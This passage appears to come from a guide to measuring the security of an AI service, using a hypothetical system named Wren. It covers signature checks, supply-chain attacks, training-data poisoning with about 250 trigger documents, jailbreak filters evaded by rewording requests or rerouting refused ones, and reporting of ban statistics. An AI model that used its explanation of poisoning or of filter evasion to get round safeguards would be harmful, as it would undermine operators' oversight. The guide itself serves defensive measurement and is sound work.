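Most failed checks have ordinary causes, so the operator needs to investigate each one to find any attacks. In the same month, Wren's servers might record 18 failures, of which 14 were damaged downloads, two were expired certificates, one was an engineer's experiment and one remains unexplained. The unexplained failure could be the only attack, so a report of "17 of 18 investigated" would not rule one out. The operator should also record whether the server refused each file or loaded it with a warning.

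A month with no failures could mean that nobody altered a file or that the check doesn't work, and planted files can distinguish between the two. The results below are invented:

| Planted file | Planted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with one byte changed | 50 | 50 |
| Altered weights, correctly signed with a stranger's key | 50 | 0 |
| Old version with a known flaw and its original signature | 50 | 0 |
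| Extra program that the signed list doesn't mention | 50 | 41 |

The first row shows that the hash check works. The second shows that the server accepts any valid signature, whoever made it. Adding a list of approved signers would fix this, and a list of approved versions would fix the problem in the third row. The overall rate, 91 of 200 or 46%, has little meaning because it depends on how many files of each kind the testers chose to plant.

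### What a valid signature doesn't show

A valid signature on a component shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Provenance checks can still catch a substituted component. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the name torchtriton, a component that test versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch needed. Machines that installed PyTorch's test version that week fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one. A check against the real package's hash would have stopped the attack.

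The same check would have passed the compromised releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor in March 2024. A contributor had spent about two years gaining the project's trust, become a maintainer, and then added the backdoor to official releases and signed them, so every signature was genuine.

A signed model can also be unsafe. A publisher may sign weights without knowing that someone poisoned the training data, or an attacker may steal the publisher's key. Some model files can run programs when a server opens them, and a signature doesn't prevent that. The share of signed components measures only where they came from, so operators should report it beside the results of separate safety tests, such as scans for hidden programs and the bypass tests described earlier.

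### Dataset records

NIST also recommends verifying the provenance of training data. For each document, the operator can record the source, the download date and a hash, and then check before training that the document still matches. The basic measure is:

coverage = documents that match a recorded source and hash ÷ all documents in the training set

Coverage of 99.9%, which would be excellent for most controls, may do very little against a deliberate attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They added documents to the training text that were designed to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the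 largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

If an attacker needed a fixed share of the dataset, verifying 99.9% of it might leave too little room for an attack. With a roughly fixed number, the size of the unverified remainder matters instead. Suppose Wren's training set has 500 million documents:

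| Coverage | Documents without verification | Attacks of 250 documents that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 99.9% | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| 99.999% | 5,000 | 20 |
| 99.99995% | 250 | 1 |

Sampling wouldn't help much. Reviewers who read a random million of the 500 million documents would have about a 39% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, and they would then have to recognise it.

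The experiment tested a fairly harmless behaviour, writing gibberish, and the researchers don't know whether the same small number of documents would be enough for more dangerous behaviours or much larger models. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which may be the hardest part. But the result is a good reason to report the number of unverified documents rather than treat a high percentage of verified ones as protection.

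Even full coverage wouldn't rule the attack out, because a matching hash shows only that the document is the one the operator recorded. If the attacker owned the website when the operator first downloaded the page, the operator would have recorded the hash of the poisoned text. A useful second measure is the largest number of documents that any one outsider, such as the owner of a web domain or of an account on a public forum, could have written or changed. If one unknown blog network supplied 40,000 of Wren's documents, its owner could have planted 250 poisoned ones among them, and every hash would still match.

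## Deciding from the numbers whether a control works

Operators usually collect the same measure every month. When it changes, they have to decide whether security improved, got worse, or stayed the same while the record changed. Every movement in the counts has at least two explanations:

| Change in the record | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
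| Recorded attempts rise | A better detector finds attacks that the old one missed | More people are attacking | Compare how many planted test events each detector finds |
| Recorded attempts fall | Attackers gave up or moved to another service | Attackers became harder to see, or a log broke | Send a test attack through every channel and read a sample of unflagged traffic |
| Confirmed successes rise | Staff investigated more cases | Attackers found a bypass that works | Compare the number of cases investigated and rerun an old set of attacks |
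| Confirmed successes fall | The control stops more attacks | Attackers hide their successes better, or staff investigated fewer cases | Compare the number of cases investigated and have testers attack the control |

A log can show no flagged requests because the logging has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a fault that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. On the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters against biological misuse and the logging of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access. A chart of flagged requests from those platforms would have shown zero for eleven months. Sending one test request a day that the filter should have blocked would have exposed the fault almost at once.

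Anthropic later had a model scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful requests the scan missed, which The Next Web doesn't report. Anthropic could estimate this by checking what share of the harmful requests in the deliberate tests the scan failed to flag.

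Attackers who move elsewhere can also make a control look more successful than it is. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a platform that resold access to Claude and automatically sent any request Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic would record a blocked attempt even if the user got an answer seconds later. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

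### When the detector changes

Suppose Wren's operator installs a new detector for stolen keys, and confirmed detections rise from 600 in one month to 900 in the next. Planted test events show that the new detector is also much better at finding attacks:

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detections | 600 | 900 |
| Share of planted events found | 50% | 90% |
| Estimated attempts (detections ÷ share found) | 1,200 | 1,000 |
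| Estimated attempts missed | 600 | 100 |

Detections rose by half, but attempts probably fell by about a sixth. Missed attempts fell by 500, and nearly all of that drop is due to the detector, which would have missed 120 if attempts had stayed at 1,200.

The fall in attempts is less certain than the fall in misses. If the testers planted 200 events each month, the estimated drop is 17%, but the true drop could be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 30%. The new detector may also find planted events more easily than real thefts. Attempts fell only if it finds more than 75% of real thefts, because 900 detections ÷ 0.75 is 1,200 attempts, the same as before. If it finds 60% of them, attempts rose to 1,500.

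The operator can check this by leaving the old detector running in the background for another month. If the old detector finds 500 thefts in the second month, compared with 600 in the first, attempts fell by about a sixth, regardless of the results from the planted events. If it finds 750, attempts rose by a quarter. This comparison assumes only that the old detector still finds the same share of thefts, which may not be true if thieves have learned to avoid it.

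### Isolating the effect of a control

To learn what a control achieved, an operator has to compare the result with what would have happened without it. Several study designs allow this comparison, but each can give a wrong answer when attackers react.

The operator can first run a new filter silently, scoring live requests without blocking any. Suppose staff find 500 successful jailbreaks of Wren in two weeks, and the silent filter flagged 400 of them. Once it starts blocking, the filter may prevent fewer than 80% of successes, because people can reword blocked requests, which they had no reason to do during the trial. If 250 of the 400 would have succeeded with new wording after a block, the filter would reduce successes only from 500 to 350, or by 30%. Silent running is better for estimating how many harmless requests a filter would block, because ordinary customers aren't trying to get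 past it. It's a poor choice for the most dangerous requests unless the existing controls stay on.

The operator can also release the filter to a random half of accounts. Random selection makes the two halves similar at the start, so a later difference is probably due to the filter. But attackers with several accounts can move to the unprotected ones. Suppose each half of Wren's accounts had 500 successes a week before the release, and afterwards the protected half has 200 and the unprotected half 800. The filter appears to have cut successes by 75%, but the total is still 1,000. The operator should watch the total as well as the difference, and put accounts that seem to belong to one person in the same group. It also shouldn't randomise by request, because an attacker could then get past the filter by resending the request.

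If a random release isn't possible, the operator can compare the period before a change with the period after it, alongside a similar series that the change didn't affect. Suppose Wren adds the filter to its API but not to its chat page:

| | Successes before | Successes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, with the new filter | 400 | 200 | −50% |
| Chat page, without it | 300 | 240 | −20% |

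Without the filter, successes through the API would probably also have fallen by 20%, to 320. On that estimate, the filter prevented 120 successes, or about 38%. But suppose 40 of the successful attacks on the chat page came from people whom the filter had driven off the API. Without the filter, successes would then have fallen to 200 on the chat page and about 267 through the API, so the filter reduced successes through the API by 25%, and successes on the two channels together by only about 6%. A better comparison would be a kind of attack that the same people are unlikely to switch to. Several months of data from before the change would also help, because they show whether the two series normally move together.

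The last design avoids live customers altogether. Testers run the same attacks on two private copies of the system, one with the control and one without it. This isolates the control's effect on those attacks, but prepared attacks don't react, so testers also need time to adapt to each copy. Controls that back each other up can look useless in such a test:

| Copy of Wren | Successful sessions out of 400 |
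|---|---|
| Both filters on | 9 |
| Only the first filter off | 11 |
| Only the second filter off | 12 |
| Both filters off | 60 |

An operator who switched off two filters one at a time might conclude that neither does much and remove both. Tests should therefore also cover combinations of controls.

These designs work well together. The operator can use a test copy before release, run the filter silently to choose its threshold, and then release it in stages to see how attackers respond.

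### Which claims an observation can refute

Even if nobody breaks Wren's new filter for a year, the filter may not be secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, builds an argument on this problem:

1. A system is secure only if certain bad things won't happen to it in the future, with no end date.
2. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no period without an attack shows that it is secure, because the attack may still come.
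3. To refute the claim that a control is *necessary* for security, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks the control.
4. Since nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can refute the claim.

Herley gives the example of a warning that a six-character password will be guessed. He has used such a password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the warning, because it has no deadline.

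As a result, controls accumulate. Any new attack is a reason to add a control, but no observation counts as a reason to remove one, and nobody can rank the controls by how much they help. Herley cites a calculation that following the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Even the limited claim that a control *improves* security can be hard to test. If people with the control suffer as many attacks as people without it, its defenders can still argue that it works. The control may be a backup, like a lifeboat, which helps passengers only if the ship sinks. Attackers may have an easier route for now. The attack may also be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. Herley estimates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a test would probably have to follow millions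 of users for several years. Each of these explanations can be true, so equal outcomes are weak evidence against a control. But if no outcome could count against it, the claim that it helps can't be tested.

Herley's own partial answer is to state the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference. For Wren, this means naming the attacker, the budget and the period:

| Claim | What would refute it |
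|---|---|
| Wren needs a second filter to be secure | Nothing that anyone could observe |
| A sufficiently determined attacker will break Wren | Nothing, because any attacker who fails may not have been determined enough |
| The second filter at least halves the successes of published jailbreaks over four weeks | A reduction clearly smaller than half |
| None of five named testers, each with a paid account and 40 hours, will find a universal jailbreak in this version by 31 March | One tester who finds one |

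 The last two claims can fail, but they cover only the attackers and dates they name.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. For an operator, this means repairing the control or narrowing the claim after a successful attack. It also helps to write down, when installing a control, what result would justify removing it. Without such a criterion, a defence like SmoothLLM, which uses a lot of compute and didn't reduce jailbreaks on average in the audit described earlier, could stay in place for years.

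### Rare losses, combined scores and distorted targets

Past losses are a poor guide when the worst loss hasn't happened yet. Suppose stolen keys cost Wren's operator $400,000 every year, while the theft of its model weights would cost $500 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss from weight theft is $5 million a year, more than twelve times the loss from stolen keys, but in most years the accounts would show only the $400,000.

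Value at risk, a common summary, can hide the theft. It is the loss that an organisation has a stated chance of not exceeding in a fixed period. At 95%, the operator's value at risk for a year is $400,000, because the theft is less likely than 5%. At 99.5%, it is just over $500 million. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the method depends heavily on its inputs and can't cover every scenario. The 1% chance of theft is itself a guess. The operator should report such a loss separately and give a range. If the chance of theft is between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss from it is between $500,000 and $25 million a year.

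Combining several measures into one score can hide a weak control. If four controls each score 80 out of 100 in one quarter, and score 95, 95, 95 and 35 in the next, the average is 80 both times. The second quarter is probably much worse, because attackers can target the weakest control. An operator that wants a short summary could report the lowest score and name the control.

Targets can make staff worse at finding attacks. Suppose Wren's monitoring team earns a bonus if detections fall by 25%. The team stops watching a channel that produces many alerts, and detections fall from 600 to 450, which meets the target. But planted events show that the share of attacks found has dropped from 50% to 30%, so attempts have risen from about 1,200 to 1,500. Paying staff for each attack they find could inflate the count instead, because they could split one campaign into fifty cases.

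A safer target is the share of planted events that the team finds, provided someone else designs them. This share can still mislead if the events are too easy to find. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a badly designed phishing test, which can produce a better success rate but reveal less about whether staff would recognise a convincing email.

The operator may also profit from slow detection, because people who break its rules often pay for their accounts. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports a calculation by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing. The calculation attributes 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 to users who broke its access rules, for instance by reselling Claude or using it in unsupported countries. Anthropic says that finding and blocking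 such users takes time. The calculation is a good reason to make someone outside the sales department responsible for the measure, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic delays on purpose.

### From a result to a repair

Wren's bypass test has thresholds for action that the operator set in advance. Routine counts need thresholds too, but they vary from week to week for ordinary reasons. Schroeder and colleagues suggest finding the normal average and setting an acceptable range around it, such as one based on the standard deviation, which measures how much readings typically vary. If readings follow a normal distribution, about 32% will fall more than one standard deviation from the average by chance, and about 5% more than two.

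Even with the wider range, an operator that tracks 20 independent measures has about a 61% chance of at least one false warning each week, so it is sensible to repeat a measurement before taking an expensive step, unless waiting would be dangerous. The operator should also calculate the average from a fixed period that staff have checked. If it keeps updating the average, an attack that grows slowly will come to look normal.

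Times to detect and contain help show where to make the repair. The Next Web describes a second incident on Anthropic's contractor platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, including about two weeks in which it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Faster containment would have made almost no difference here, so the repair should go into detection. (This may be the case that Bloomberg reported in April, since the timing and the contractors match, but The Next Web doesn't connect the two.)

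The operator then has to check that repairs happen. In action MS-2.7-006, NIST asks organisations to measure the rate at which they carry out recommendations from security checks and incidents, and to assess how quickly the system improves as a result. A simple version is:

fix rate = fixes that a retest confirmed ÷ recommendations due in the period

The denominator should include recommendations that staff postponed or decided to ignore. Otherwise a team could reach 100% by dropping the difficult ones. Wren's results for one quarter might look like this:

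| Severity | Due | Staff marked as done | Retest confirmed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Moderate | 15 | 11 | 9 | 60% |
| Minor | 20 | 19 | 18 | 90% |
| All | 40 | 32 | 28 | 70% |

The team could truthfully report that it had marked 80% of recommendations as done even if four of the five critical weaknesses were still open. The operator should publish the rate for each severity level and the age of the oldest critical weakness. A later update can also break a fix, so testers should repeat earlier retests regularly. NIST asks for this kind of continuing check in action MS-2.7-009.

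### Publishing a figure

A published figure needs enough information for readers to rule out the other explanations for it. The table lists what to include, and compares the list with the account bans that Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a public page that it last updated in July:

| What readers need | What Anthropic gives for its 11.4 million bans |
|---|---|
| A definition of the event | Bans for breaking its policies, including its usage policy, terms of service and rules on supported regions; no breakdown by reason |
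| The unit of count and any linking rule | Accounts; no estimate of how many people held them |
| The denominator | None |
| The period and the products covered | January to June 2026; products not stated |
| Changes to rules or detectors since the last figure | None listed |
| An estimate of what detection missed, with its uncertainty | None |
| The cost to innocent users | 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans |
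| Who counted and who checked | Anthropic's own count; no outside check mentioned |

(A test result also needs the attacker's knowledge and budget, the number of tries and the judge's error rates.)

The definition should depend on what people did, because operators often can't establish why they did it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic couldn't say that the scientists in its five biological-misuse cases intended any harm.

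Anthropic presents its ban counts as enforcement data. They indicate how much enforcement it does, but they can't show how much abuse there was or what share of it Anthropic caught. The counts begin with the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversed bans | Reversed bans ÷ appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
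| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last period. One possible reason is that Claude gained customers. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that its paid subscribers more than doubled early in the year, based on card payments by US consumers. That alone wouldn't explain an eightfold rise, though free accounts may have grown faster. The rise could also reflect better detection, or a few campaigns that opened huge numbers of accounts.

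A wider definition is a less likely explanation for this rise. In August, Anthropic (2025) described the bans as penalties for breaking its usage policy. In January, Anthropic (2026) added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, but the July description was the same as January's. The wider definition makes comparisons with early 2025 doubtful, and a note beside the figure would have warned readers.

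The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. The 42,000 reversed bans are about 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate is probably higher because many innocent people don't appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been banned by mistake. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having separate staff review a random sample of unappealed bans.

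The same page is more informative about reports of child sexual abuse material. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching images against known material, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 from other cases. The split shows that the classifier produced only a small part of the total. However, the three categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254. Anthropic also counted pieces of content in 2025 but reports in 2026, so the two years aren't directly comparable.

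Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is clearer about scope. Its overview names the service and the dates, and says the data excludes features of Claude.ai that the EU law doesn't cover. A similar note would improve the count of bans, and the next edition will need one. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that from 8 July Anthropic could ask users of its consumer plans to prove their identity. Sostav reports tighter checks in August and September and mass blocking of Russian accounts in October. Identity checks could reduce bans by keeping rule-breakers from opening accounts, or increase them by exposing existing accounts. Readers won't be able to tell which happened without the dates of these changes and a separate count of bans for each reason.
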